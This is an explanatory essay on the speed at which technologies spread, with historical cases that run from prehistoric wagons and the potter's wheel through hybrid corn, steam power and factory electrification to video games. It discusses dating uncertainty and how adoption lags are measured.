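Burmeister warns in *Innovation as a Possibility* that the connections between early finds like these are hypothetical and that archaeologists rarely recognise interruptions. On a map, though, the finds look like evidence of a single continuous spread.

The drawing from Bronocice and the tracks from Flintbek, about 800 km apart, are dated too imprecisely to show how fast wagons spread or in which direction. The drawing could be up to 246 years older than the tracks, and with that gap wagons could have spread north-west at a little over 3 km a year. It could also be 40 years younger, which would reverse the direction. If both date from 3400 BC, wagons could have spread at any speed, or people in the two places could have invented them separately.

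Dates can show the direction of spread only if the spread took longer than the dating error. A technology moving 10 km a year covers 800 km in 80 years, and the uncertainty in the Bronocice date alone is three times as long. The same dates therefore support opposite readings. *A new Early Bronze Age wagon model from the Carpathian Basin* (Bondár and Székely, 2011) concludes that vehicles appeared more or less simultaneously in several places. Klimscha's *Wheeled Vehicles* suggests that a single invention reached the North Sea, the Baltic, the Alps and the Black Sea quickly, perhaps within a century.

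More radiocarbon dates of the same quality would not settle this. Other evidence might:

- **Early experiments.** If several regions had their own crude prototypes, that would point to several inventions. Archaeologists have found none so far, and the wheels from the Ljubljana Marshes already have a fairly advanced design.
- **Design.** Distant regions are unlikely to arrive at the same arbitrary details by chance. In the Alps, people built two-wheeled carts whose axles turned with the wheels, while vehicles elsewhere had fixed axles. This could mean separate inventions, but Klimscha interprets it as local adaptation of an older design.
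- **Words.** If one language borrowed its terms for wheel and axle from another, its speakers probably learned about wagons from their neighbours. The University of Copenhagen project Roots of Europe's *Wheels, Wagons and Words* is using such loanwords to look for the place of origin. However, people can also borrow a new word for something they already have.

A single invention of the wagon that spread fast seems more likely than several independent ones. The necessary skills had existed for thousands of years. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* describes much older discs that turned on a rod, and cattle bones from the Near East show signs of heavy pulling from as early as the seventh millennium BC. If people in several regions could have invented the wagon at any time in those millennia, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all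 to do so within a few centuries.

Separate inventions at about the same time would be less of a coincidence if something else, such as the training of oxen, had changed everywhere at once. But Klimscha also finds that contacts between distant regions had become much closer by the early fourth millennium, which would have helped a single invention to spread. People may have passed on only the idea, since a carpenter who had heard about a wagon, or seen one once, could have built a different version at home.

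### Where wheeled vehicles arrived, and where they didn't

Estimating how fast wheeled vehicles spread requires choosing an origin, even though the origin is disputed. The table below assumes that they spread from the north-western coast of the Black Sea, starting between 3900 and 3500 BC. The slowest speed is based on the earliest start and the latest arrival, and the fastest on the latest start and the earliest arrival. The distances are measured in straight lines, so the real routes were longer.

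| Place | Earliest date (BC) | Distance (km) | Implied speed (km a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronocice, Poland | 3631–3380 | 900 | 1.7 to no upper limit |
| Uruk, Iraq (if the signs show wagons) | 3641–3370 | 2,100 | 4.0 to no upper limit |
| Flintbek, Germany | 3420–3385 | 1,700 | 3.3–21 |
| Ljubljana Marshes, Slovenia | 3357–3116 | 1,250 | 1.6–8.7 |
| Harappa, Pakistan | About 2600 | 4,000 | 3.1–4.4 |
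| Egypt | 2400–2300 | 1,850 | 1.2–1.7 |
| Eastern England | About 1300 | 2,300 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Northern China | About 1200 | 6,700 | 2.5–2.9 |

If wheeled vehicles spread from Uruk, with the same starting dates, the distance to Flintbek would be about 3,800 km and the speed 7–48 km a year. If they were invented independently in several places, most of these speeds would be meaningless.

The later arrivals have much narrower ranges, but we don't necessarily know more about them, because a few centuries of uncertainty make little difference to an average over 2,000 years. Such an average can also hide a long period in which wheels didn't spread. Wagons had reached Flintbek in Germany by about 3400 BC. Eastern England is only about 700 km further on, but the oldest wheel known from there, at Flag Fen near Peterborough, dates from about 1300 BC. An average of 1 km a year describes neither the rapid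 spread to Germany nor the 2,000-year gap that followed. Part of that gap may exist only because older British wheels rotted away.

At Harappa, a fragment of a possible model wagon may be several centuries older than the date in the table. Mischka lists radiocarbon dates for hearths above and below it. The upper hearths should be younger, but they are about 700 radiocarbon years older than the lower ones. Someone may have mixed up the labels, or later digging may have disturbed the layers. Until this is resolved, the thousands of model carts made from about 2600 BC are a safer starting point.

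Egyptians had cattle and lived fairly near people who used wagons, but the wheel reached Egypt only around 2400–2300 BC, and they first used it on siege equipment. Klimscha suggests that wheeled vehicles were impractical on the Nile's flood plain, where people used sledges instead. People also moved heavy loads by river. The delay probably had more to do with the limited usefulness of wagons in Egypt than with how quickly knowledge of them spread.

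The earliest known wheeled vehicles in China were mostly light, horse-drawn chariots with spoked wheels. The oldest well-preserved examples come from burials at Anyang from about 1200 BC. The spoked wheel was effectively a new technology, and its origin is also disputed. The radiocarbon dates in *Chariots in the Eurasian Steppe* make steppe chariots at least as old as the first comparable vehicles in the Near East. If chariots spread from the southern Urals starting around 2000 BC, they covered the 4,500 km to Anyang at almost 6 km a year, about twice the speed in the table.

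### Wheels without carts in the Americas

Mesoamerican craftspeople made clay animals that rolled on wheels and axles. Alacoque and colleagues show one, a dog from the eighth century AD. There is no good evidence of contact with the Old World at that time, so people must have invented the wheel at least twice. Yet nobody has found a full-sized cart in the Americas from before Europeans arrived.

The absence of wagons in Mesoamerica is usually explained by the lack of animals to pull them. Horses had died out in the Americas thousands of years earlier, and there were no domestic cattle. Llamas lived far to the south and were better at carrying packs than hauling wagons. Much of the terrain was also steep, and people already moved goods on their backs or by canoe. This explanation fits Klimscha's view that trained pairs of cattle were the decisive part of the wagon, because the woodwork was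 comparatively simple.

But people can push a handcart or a wheelbarrow without animals. If Carpathian miners invented the first carts to push by hand, the lack of draught animals can't fully explain why Mesoamericans had no carts. Handcarts may be less obvious than they seem today, though. Wheelbarrows became common in China only about 2,000 years ago, more than a millennium after the chariots at Anyang. The lack of draught animals is probably the most important part of the explanation, but with only one case it is hard to separate its effect from those of terrain and established transport.

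### How archaeologists recognise a potter's wheel

Few early potter's wheels survive, so archaeologists usually identify them from marks on pots. The first wheel users built a rough pot from rolls of clay and then used the wheel's rotation to thin and smooth it, a method called wheel-coiling. A modern potter instead throws a pot by shaping a lump of clay while it spins.

A pot built from coils and shaped on a wheel can look thrown, because both methods leave parallel horizontal lines. In *The innovation of the potter's wheel*, Baldi and Roux (2016) look for these lines together with cracks and ridges that follow the joins between coils. Under a microscope, the joins may still be visible, and the pores in the clay show how rotation deformed it. In *How the Uruk Potters Used the Wheel* (Baldi 2021), three experienced potters made replica bowls by different methods to compare with ancient pieces.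 Baldi cautions that such tests can show that a method could have produced a mark, but can't rule out other methods.

The start date for the potter's wheel varies by more than 1,000 years depending on the definition. Some potters in Mesopotamia probably turned pots on a pivot to paint them before 4600 BC, but they did not use the rotation to shape the clay. Wheel-coiling began in the southern Levant, roughly modern Israel, Palestine and Jordan, between 4500 and 4000 BC. In Klimscha's data, finds of potter's wheels increase sharply only between 3300 and 3000 BC. Counting only thrown pots would give an even later start date.

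Potters in northern Mesopotamia used the wheel before city-builders from the south arrived there. Archaeologists had linked the potter's wheel to the first cities of southern Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, assuming that potters there adopted it to mass-produce coarse bevelled-rim bowls, but these bowls were not thrown on a wheel.

### Arrival, disappearance and return

The first wheel-coiled pots in the southern Levant were small bowls, probably lamps for ceremonies. In northern Mesopotamia, wheel-coiling appeared at Tell Feres, a village in north-eastern Syria, around 3900–3800 BC. Potters there used it only for one kind of fine bowl, which made up about 0.7% of the pottery. The best-preserved examples came from the main hall of an elite building. The bowls' rim diameters varied by only about 2%, which implies a lot of practice, yet the village had very few of these bowls. Baldi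 and Roux infer that one or two specialists supplied the whole community and probably travelled between sites.

Baldi and Roux leave open whether the technique spread from the Levant to northern Mesopotamia or people invented it twice. Finds from Lebanon, which lies between the two regions, include bowls in both regional shapes. Potters started the northern-style bowls from coils 2–2.5 cm thick, while potters in the southern Levant used 1 cm coils. The difference suggests two craft traditions, but one could have split from the other, and nobody has yet found the two types of bowl together in well-dated layers.

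The table assumes a single origin in the southern Levant between 4500 and 4000 BC. The dates outside northern Mesopotamia are approximate.

| Place | Earliest date | Distance (km) | Implied speed (km a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Mesopotamia | 3900–3800 BC | 700 | 1.0–7.0 |
| Egypt | 2600–2400 BC | 500 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Crete | About 1900 BC | 1,000 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Southern Spain | About 800 BC | 3,700 | 1.0–1.2 |
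| Southern Britain | About 100 BC | 3,600 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Japan | AD 400–450 | 8,800 | 1.8–2.0 |

Some wheel-made pots from mainland Greece are several centuries older than those from Crete. Phoenician traders and settlers brought the wheel to southern Spain by sea. Potters from Korea brought it to Japan, where local people continued to make other pottery by hand. Potters in China had used the wheel since the third millennium BC and may have invented it independently. If they did, the wheel never made the journey that the figure for Japan measures. The Americas are missing from the table because people there shaped pots by hand or in moulds until Europeans brought the wheel in the sixteenth century.

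These averages are even less reliable than those for wagons, because the technique repeatedly died out. In the southern Levant, it disappeared when the societies that had first used it collapsed. It returned in the third millennium BC among potters who worked for palaces, and Roux (2009) describes two of their turntables, found in place at the fortified town of Tell Yarmuth. It disappeared again when the palaces fell. In the second millennium, migrants from the north brought it back for good. Northern Mesopotamian potters also lost it at least twice, around 3800 BC and soon after 3100 BC.

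If a technique disappears from a region and later returns, any later spread from there should be timed from its return. The table gives a speed of 0.2–0.4 km a year for the potter's wheel reaching Egypt, but for much of the period behind that figure, nobody in the southern Levant could have taught Egyptians the technique. If Egyptians learned it after it returned there, some time after 3000 BC, it travelled 500 km in at most 600 years, or at least 0.8 km a year. The wheel's slow average speed across the Near East reflects lost skills as much as slow learning.

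### Why wagons spread faster

Wagon use spread across much of Europe within a few centuries, while the potter's wheel took more than 2,000 years to become established in the region where it first appeared. Draught animals and terrain help explain where people used wagons, but they cannot explain the slow spread of the potter's wheel, which depends on neither. They don't fully explain the spread of wagons either, because farmers in Greece and Britain had cattle, yet there is no sign that they built wagons when people in Germany did.

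Prestige also doesn't distinguish wagons from the potter's wheel, because both technologies had it. Wealthy people wanted wheel-made bowls, and wagons soon became status symbols that people were buried with. Prestige may have helped both to spread at first. But wagons were also useful on ordinary farms, for bringing in hay or working distant fields, so demand for them did not depend on an elite.

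How people organised the work explains more. A household that makes a few pots a year gains little from a wheel, but a full-time potter can recover the time spent learning to use one. Baldi and Roux show that even specialists did not at first adopt the wheel to save time. Potters at Tell Feres already had quicker ways to make bowls in quantity, and they never used wheel-coiling for everyday pots. Different groups of potters made different wares and taught their own methods to their apprentices. In the southern Levant, the wheel finally came into lasting use once specialists made all the pottery.

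Roman Britain shows that a technique did not have to be a luxury to disappear. Potters there used the wheel for everyday tableware, but after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century, potters in Britain stopped using it for about three centuries. Roman potters, like those at Tell Feres, depended on customers outside their own households, and they lost their living when the towns and markets declined.

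Long apprenticeships made such losses more likely, because the skill survived only if potters trained successors. Suppose a region has two wheel potters in each generation, and each has a 30% chance of leaving no trained successor. The chance that both fail is 0.3², or 9%, so the chance that the skill dies out within ten generations is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. With ten potters in each generation, it would be less than 0.01%. The real risk was higher, because the fall of a palace could put every potter out of work at once. Wagon building was less likely to be lost, because it used skills that carpenters needed anyway, and a carpenter could copy a finished wagon by studying it.

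People sometimes abandoned wheeled transport. The historian Richard Bulliet, who helped develop the copper-mine theory, argued in the 1970s that pack camels had replaced carts across much of the Middle East by the early Middle Ages. Camels were cheaper and did not need roads, so people gave up the wheel because they had something better, not because nobody knew how to make one.

Wagons may also have fallen out of use more often than we can tell. Finds of the earliest wagons are so rare that a region could have gone without them for 200 years and left the same record as one that used them throughout. Pottery leaves a clearer record. If 0.7% of a village's potsherds come from wheel-made bowls, a random sample of 1,500 sherds has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing none, so a gap in the pottery record is good evidence that potters had stopped using the wheel.

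## Measuring the spread of industrial technologies from adoption records

Archaeologists can show that a village had a potter's wheel, but they can rarely tell how many of its potters used one. For industrial technologies, governments and companies kept yearly figures from the nineteenth century onwards, such as the tonnage of steamships, the number of telephones and the acres sown with a new seed. Economists can fit curves to these figures with almost no error in dating. The main difficulties are now deciding what to count and what date to measure from.

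### Hybrid corn, state by state

Hybrid corn is seed from a cross between specially inbred parent plants. It yields about 15–20% more than ordinary corn, and American farmers could buy it in commercial quantities from the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states, year by year, and fitted a logistic curve to each state. The logistic function can be rearranged to give a straight line:

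ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

Here P is the percentage in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed and a sets the curve's position in time.

Griliches plotted the data on special graph paper and tried different ceilings until the points seemed to form a straight line. He then fitted the line using only the years in which a state's use was between about 5% and 95% of its ceiling. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so he defined the start as the date when use reached 10% of the ceiling. At that point P/(K − P) is 1/9, whose natural logarithm is about −2.2, so the start date is (−2.2 − a)/b.

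For Iowa, the ceiling was 100%, b was 1.02 and the start was 4.34 years before 1940, so a was about 2.23. The formula gives 5% for 1935, when t is −5 and a + bt is −2.87, and 90% for 1940, when t is 0. The actual figures were 6% and 90%. The 10–90 time was 4.4/1.02, or 4.3 years.

| State | Start | Speed (b) | Ceiling | 10–90 time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
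| Kansas | 1940.4 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Texas | 1943.6 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Alabama | 1947.8 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Alabama started adopting hybrid corn 12 years after Iowa and then took twice as long, and the two delays had different causes. Hybrid corn was a breeding method, and each region needed its own varieties. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, notes that good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so Alabama farmers had nothing suitable to buy in 1940. Seed companies had gone first to the places where farmers grew the most corn, and most southern research stations had produced little of use.

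Once the seed was available, the speed of adoption depended largely on profit. The percentage gain from hybrids was similar everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger where yields were already high. A 20% improvement adds 10 bushels to an acre that yields 50, but only 4 to an acre that yields 20. Profit also helps explain the ceilings on adoption. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, farmers stopped expanding their use of hybrids at 30–60% of their acreage because hybrids were unprofitable on the poorer land.

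Poverty might instead explain the slow adoption, since areas with poor corn mostly had poor farmers too. Griliches conceded that the two explanations are hard to separate, but pointed to the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor and still adopted hybrids slowly.

Almost no farmer planted hybrid corn on all his land the first time. Most tried it on a small part and expanded later, so the share of farmers who had used it was much higher than the share of land planted with it. Hybrid corn would therefore appear to have spread faster in a survey of farmers than in the acreage figures.

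### Inferring an adoption lag from a usage curve

For most technologies and countries, statisticians recorded totals, such as tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours of electricity, but not the share of potential users who had adopted the technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used such totals for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

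The method relies on the shape of each country's curve. A 2008 draft of the same paper, by Comin and Hobijn (2008), sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the total, so that the slope of the curve is a growth rate.
2. Adjust for the size and income of the economy, because large, rich countries use more of almost everything.
3. Assume that a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions. When a country has only a few versions, each new one raises use by a large proportion. Later ones matter less, so growth slows down.
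4. Estimate from American data how growth slows with time since adoption, and assume that the pattern is the same everywhere.
5. For every other country, find the adoption date and the overall level of use that best fit its curve.

Leaving out the adjustment for income, the equation is

ln(use) = h + gt + c × ln(t − T)

where T is the year of adoption, h is the height of the curve and g is a long-run trend. The last term makes use grow by c/(t − T) a year on top of the trend. Suppose c is 1, and use in some country is growing 5 percentage points faster than the trend in 1920. Then t − T must be 1/0.05, or 20 years, and the country adopted in 1900. If the extra growth were 2.5 points, it would have adopted in 1880. The height h plays no part in this calculation, so a country with few steamships and a country with many can have the same adoption date.

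Comin and Hobijn illustrate the method with merchant steamships and motor ships. They measure adoption lags from 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat. The American curve was already fairly flat early in the records, which implies adoption in 1813, a lag of 25 years. Argentina's curve was steeper, which implies adoption in 1868, a lag of 80 years. The implied dates for Japan and Nigeria are 1901 and 1959, lags of 113 and 171 years.

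A country's estimated adoption date can be decades later than its first use of a technology. The Japanese steam warship *Kanrin Maru* crossed the Pacific in 1860, four decades before Japan's estimated date. Warships don't count towards merchant tonnage, and the model also fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed most of the merchant fleet. The estimated date is the one that makes a country's whole curve look most like the American one, so losses in a later war can distort it.

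Many curves give no usable date. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology and discarded about a third. Most of the discarded curves implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. This can happen when the records begin only after growth has slowed, or when civil war or decolonisation has disrupted the curve. Usable estimates for old technologies are especially rare in poor countries, and old technologies have the longest lags, so the average lag for poor countries is probably too short.

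The lags also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the draft. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variance and differences between countries for 18%, so a forecaster's choice of past technology matters more than the choice of country.

How quickly a country adopts technologies relative to others can also change. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950. They adopted later inventions about as fast as other rich countries did, and their economies grew very quickly over the same decades.

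### Longer and shorter lags

In a 2026 working paper, WIPO extended the estimates to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The table shows a selection.

| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag (years) | Countries with a usable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 of 63 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 29 of 68 |
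| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 71 of 73 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Some of these figures differ by a few years from those in WIPO's main report, which leaves generative AI out of the estimates because it is too new.

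The lags are much shorter for recent technologies, but they are not all measured from the same stage. For mobile phones, the lag is measured from 1973, when engineers had a working prototype. Measuring from 1979, when the first commercial network opened in Tokyo, would cut the average lag from 14 years to 8, the same as for 2G. For 2G, 3G and 4G, the lag is measured from when the first network opened to customers. These networks were also upgrades, since operators already had customers, masts and permission to use the airwaves.

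Electric cars are the main exception to the trend, but their average lag of 37 years is mostly a result of the start date. The lag is counted from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and almost every country's estimated adoption date falls within a few years of 2010, the first year of the data. The average would be close to zero if counted from the first mass-market electric cars, which went on sale around 2010, and more than a century if counted from the electric cars of the 1890s. WIPO attributes the long lag to the need for charging stations and grid capacity and to late government incentives, and both probably did slow adoption.

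The estimated lags for the newest technologies are also short compared with the errors the method allows. WIPO, like Comin and Hobijn, keeps an estimate unless it puts adoption more than ten years before invention. A ten-year error would matter little for the telegraph, but it is five times the average lag for 4G. At least a tenth of the countries have a negative lag for 4G. The technology clearly reached most countries within a few years, but the difference between 2 years for 4G and 6 for the internet may not be meaningful.

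### Use per person and the end of the S-curve

A country's population limits how many people can adopt a technology, but not how much each of them uses it. A household that first connected to the grid for a few light bulbs might later buy a refrigerator, a washing machine and an air conditioner. If the share of connected homes rises from 90% to 99% over 23 years while electricity use per connected home grows by 3% a year, total use more than doubles, even though adoption is almost complete.

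Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that this is a general problem. In their data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, diffusion does not follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is included. A curve that never levels off has no ceiling from which to calculate a 10–90 time. For measures like electricity per person, the usage lag is more useful because it doesn't depend on a ceiling.

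Comin and Mestieri found that newer technologies reached poorer countries sooner than older ones had, but that these countries fell further behind richer ones in how much they used them. The table shows the values on their fitted trend lines for technologies invented in 1820 and 1970.

| Measure | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 12 years |
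| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 16 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 26% |

The gap in arrival between Western and other countries shrank from 42 years to about 4, while intensity of use in other countries fell from over half the Western level to about a quarter. Individual technologies vary widely around the trend in intensity, so the trend doesn't reliably predict how intensively any one technology is used.

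The average gap in use is also larger than usually reported. Comin and Mestieri's average of 47% for non-Western countries covers every country in the sample, including the Western ones, which average 100% by definition. Without the Western countries, the average is about 36%. WIPO's headline figure of 53% for developing economies has the same problem. The working paper's separate estimate for developing economies alone is 44%.

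The 2006 paper found that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4% a year, enough to halve a gap in 17 years. This convergence is compatible with the widening gap. Late adopters catch up for a while as a technology matures, but the gap that remains in the long run has been larger for newer technologies than for older ones.

The two kinds of delay had different effects on incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of the increase in this gap. Late arrival caused much of the increase in the nineteenth century, and low intensity caused most of it in the twentieth. The model doesn't explain why intensity was low. Its estimate for cars, for example, would combine the effects of bad roads, high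 taxes and scarce credit.

WIPO reports that among technologies invented before 1990, the gap in intensity of use between developing and advanced economies was wider for newer ones, but this pattern reversed for technologies invented later. Developing countries' intensity of use was 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. The later group consists only of the three mobile generations, for which WIPO measures how many people live within range of a signal. Someone who cannot afford a phone therefore counts as much as someone who is online all day. Coverage also cannot exceed 100% of the population, so the gap has to close once the leading countries reach that limit. For mobile phones and the internet, the same estimates put average intensity at only about 43% and 44%, and these averages again include the advanced economies.

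Wind power is better evidence, because the data measure electricity actually generated, and average intensity is 99%. But usable estimates exist for only 32 countries. The widening of the gap over two centuries is much better established than its recent reversal.

### What steam was waiting for

Adoption records show how long a delay lasted but not what happened during it. With steam, engineers spent much of the delay inventing better engines.

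Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam engines would later drive factories, ships and carriages, but Newcomen's could do none of these well. It burned so much coal that it paid mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. It also moved a beam up and down, which suited a pump but not a mill. Some factory owners got around this by using an engine to pump water uphill and letting the water run back down over a water wheel.

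James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine design in 1769, and his engines began to turn factory machinery directly in the 1780s. But water wheels still supplied far more power to British industry than steam did in 1800, and steam did not catch up until around 1830.

Transport needed another advance because Watt's engines were too heavy to pull themselves along. Inventors had to learn to work safely with high-pressure steam before they could make smaller engines. The first steam locomotive ran on rails in 1804, and a regular steamboat service opened on the Hudson River in 1807, almost a century after Newcomen's engine.

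On farms, horses outlasted the steam engine. Steam could drive a stationary threshing machine, but an engine on wheels was too heavy for most fields and packed down the soil. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. The American census of 1860 reported that railways seemed to raise both the number and the value of horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at more than 25 million around 1918, two centuries after Newcomen's steam engine.

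The petrol tractor, which gave more power for its weight, finally replaced the horses. Early tractors could pull a plough but could not drive between rows of growing corn without crushing the plants, so corn farmers still needed horses for part of the work. Tractors that could do nearly every job on a farm became common only in the 1930s.

The length of the delay therefore depends on whether Newcomen's pump and the steamship count as one technology. Comin and Hobijn measure steamship lags from 1788. If they measured from 1712, every lag would be 76 years longer, and the American one would rise from 25 years to 101. For most of that time, nobody could have sold shipowners an engine that would drive a ship at a profit, so they were not being slow. They were in much the same position as the Alabama farmers who had no suitable hybrid seed to buy.

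### Rebuilding factories around the electric motor

Electric motors were good enough to drive factory machinery in 1900, long before most factories relied on them. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that owners had good reasons to delay redesigning their factories.

Many owners took an intermediate step between one large motor for the whole factory and a separate motor for each machine. They divided their machines into groups, each driven by a medium-sized motor and a short shaft. This wasted less power than the long shafts and belts had, and a broken belt no longer stopped the whole factory.

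Once each machine had its own motor, roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts, which made construction cheaper. Skylights and overhead cranes could use the space that belts had filled. Managers could also stop or rearrange one department while the others kept working. But engineers and architects had to learn how to design and run such factories, largely by building them.

Scrapping a working steam plant could be unprofitable even when an electric one was cheaper to run. Suppose a steam plant costs $10 per unit of output to run, an electric plant costs $8, and a new building and machines add $3 per unit for either type. An owner building from scratch would choose electricity, at $11 per unit instead of $13 for steam. But an owner who already has a steam plant would keep it, because running it costs $10 per unit and replacing it with an electric plant would raise that to $11.

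Growing industries switched to electricity first because they were building new plants anyway. Many early adopters had to generate their own electricity, but switching became more attractive as utilities built large power stations and sold electricity more cheaply.

A rough calculation shows how much of the delay could come from the slow replacement of old plants. If factories last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, and every new one from 1900 is electric, then the electric share reaches 50% in 1920 and about 73% in 1929. The actual shares were about 50% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The close match is partly luck, since many owners put motors into old buildings and total output was growing. But the calculation shows that electrification could have taken decades even if every owner had known from the start that electricity was better.

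## Measuring the spread of video games and other household devices

Economists can measure the electrification of factories by the share of machinery that ran on electric motors. Household devices have no such obvious measure. A researcher can count the homes that own a device, the people who live in those homes, the people who use it or the money spent on it. How long video games took to spread depends heavily on which measure the researcher chooses.

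### From the laboratory to the phone

In 1958 the physicist William Higinbotham built a tennis game on an oscilloscope to entertain visitors to Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1962 programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished *Spacewar!*, a duel between two spaceships, on a computer that cost about $120,000. Neither game was for sale to the public. The first home console, the Magnavox Odyssey, reached shops in 1972. According to ROTEL's *The Evolution of Electronic Games*, the Odyssey began to sell well when Atari's table-tennis game, *Pong*, became popular in arcades.

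Americans spent more than $8 billion in arcades in 1981, $7 billion in 1982 and $5 billion in 1983, according to trade figures in Sega Retro's *Video Arcades' New Hope* (1984). The home market peaked slightly later. *A Competitive Assessment of the U.S. Video Game Industry* (Watkins, 1984) estimates that American consumption of arcade machines, consoles, cartridges and handheld games rose from $215 million in 1978 to $3.7 billion in 1982, roughly doubling each year on average. Consumption in the first half of 1983 was 27% lower than a year earlier. The industry's revenue fell from $3.2 billion in 1983 to about $100 million in 1985, according to the radio station KMUW.

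The crash was milder in Japan, where Nintendo launched a new console in 1983. The Computer History Museum's *Nintendo Ups the Ante* describes how the company brought the console to America in 1985. Nintendo had also sold handheld games since 1980, and in 1989 it released the Game Boy, a handheld that took cartridges. Nokia put the game *Snake* on its mobile phones in 1997, and smartphone owners could download games from app stores starting in 2008.

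### Homes, people and players

*Silicon Valley Fever*, a 1984 book quoted on Chinese Wikipedia, estimated that 8 million American homes, about one in ten, had a video game connected to the television in 1982. The same passage cites an Atari survey in which 86% of Americans aged 13 to 20 had played some kind of video game. Atari had an interest in reporting a high number, but the gap between owning and playing is plausible because teenagers could play in arcades or at a friend's house.

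Later figures for American homes come from several market researchers. HispanicAd's *Video-Game Penetration Grows* (2001) reports a Yankee Group survey, while Next TV's *Nielsen Releases Video-Game Data* (2007) and Game Informer (2010) report Nielsen's figures. Statista's *Percentage of U.S. households that own a video game system* (2012) reports a Centris survey, and the figure in Macmillan's *The Business of Digital Gaming* comes from the industry's trade association. The percentages for 1982 and 2001 are the reported number of homes divided by all American households.

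| Date | Share of American homes | What the researchers counted | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About 10% | Games connected to a television | *Silicon Valley Fever* |
| 2001 | About 33% | Consoles | Yankee Group |
| 2004 | 35% | Consoles, in homes with a television | Nielsen |
| 2006 | 41% | Consoles, in homes with a television | Nielsen |
| January 2010 | 54% | Consoles or handhelds | Nielsen |
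| Late 2010 | 37% | Video game systems | Centris |
| Mid-2010s | 51% | Consoles | Trade association |

The two figures for 2010 differ by 17 percentage points. Nielsen's figure includes handhelds, which explains some of the difference. But the Centris figure is lower than Nielsen's figure for consoles alone four years earlier, so the two firms probably surveyed people differently. The table has no figure for the 1990s. A widely repeated estimate is that about 30% of American homes had a Nintendo console in 1990, which would mean ownership barely grew over the following decade.

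Counting people instead of homes gives a higher figure for the spread of consoles, while counting only users gives a lower one. At the end of 2006, 52% of Americans in homes with a television lived with a console, although only 41% of those homes had one. Console homes had 3.2 people on average and the others 2.1, because families with children were the main buyers. Only 33% of people had used a console for at least a minute that autumn, and a fifth of the players accounted for three-quarters of the playing time.

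The latest worldwide count is a forecast by the market research firm Newzoo of 3.70 billion players in 2026, about 45% of humanity, reported in GamesBeat's *Global players could reach 4 billion by 2029* (2026). Of these, 3.10 billion play on mobile devices, 977 million on computers and 651 million on consoles, and some use more than one. According to Statista, Newzoo counts anyone who has played in the past six months, however rarely.

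### Three spread times from one history

The table calculates three spread times for video games. The last column shows how much each changes with other reasonable dates.

| Interval | Dates used | Years | Years with other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention to first sale | 1958 to 1972 | 14 | 3–24 |
| First sale to half of American homes | 1972 to 2009 | 37 | 34 to over 40 |
| First sale to a third of humanity | 1972 to 2020 | 48 | 42–48 |

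The first interval depends on what counts as the invention. Macmillan describes an American patent from 1948 for a game played on a cathode ray tube, which would make the interval 24 years. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, date the invention to 1972 and the launch to 1975, a gap of three years. They use the last patent before launch as the date of invention and count a product as launched when its sales become substantial.

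Such disagreements over launch dates are common. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016), in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?*, note that earlier studies gave launch dates for the microwave oven in America that differed by up to 11 years. They avoid the problem by measuring a product's spread from when 1% of a country's households own it.

For the second interval, the share of homes with a console or a handheld passed one half some time before January 2010. Counting consoles alone, the share passed one half a few years later. The figure applies only to a rich country. Sood and Van den Bulte studied 15 household products in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010. They found that the gap between rich and poor countries had widened in the speed of reaching 50% of households, but not in the speed of reaching 10%. In India, none of the products went from 1% to 50% in that period.

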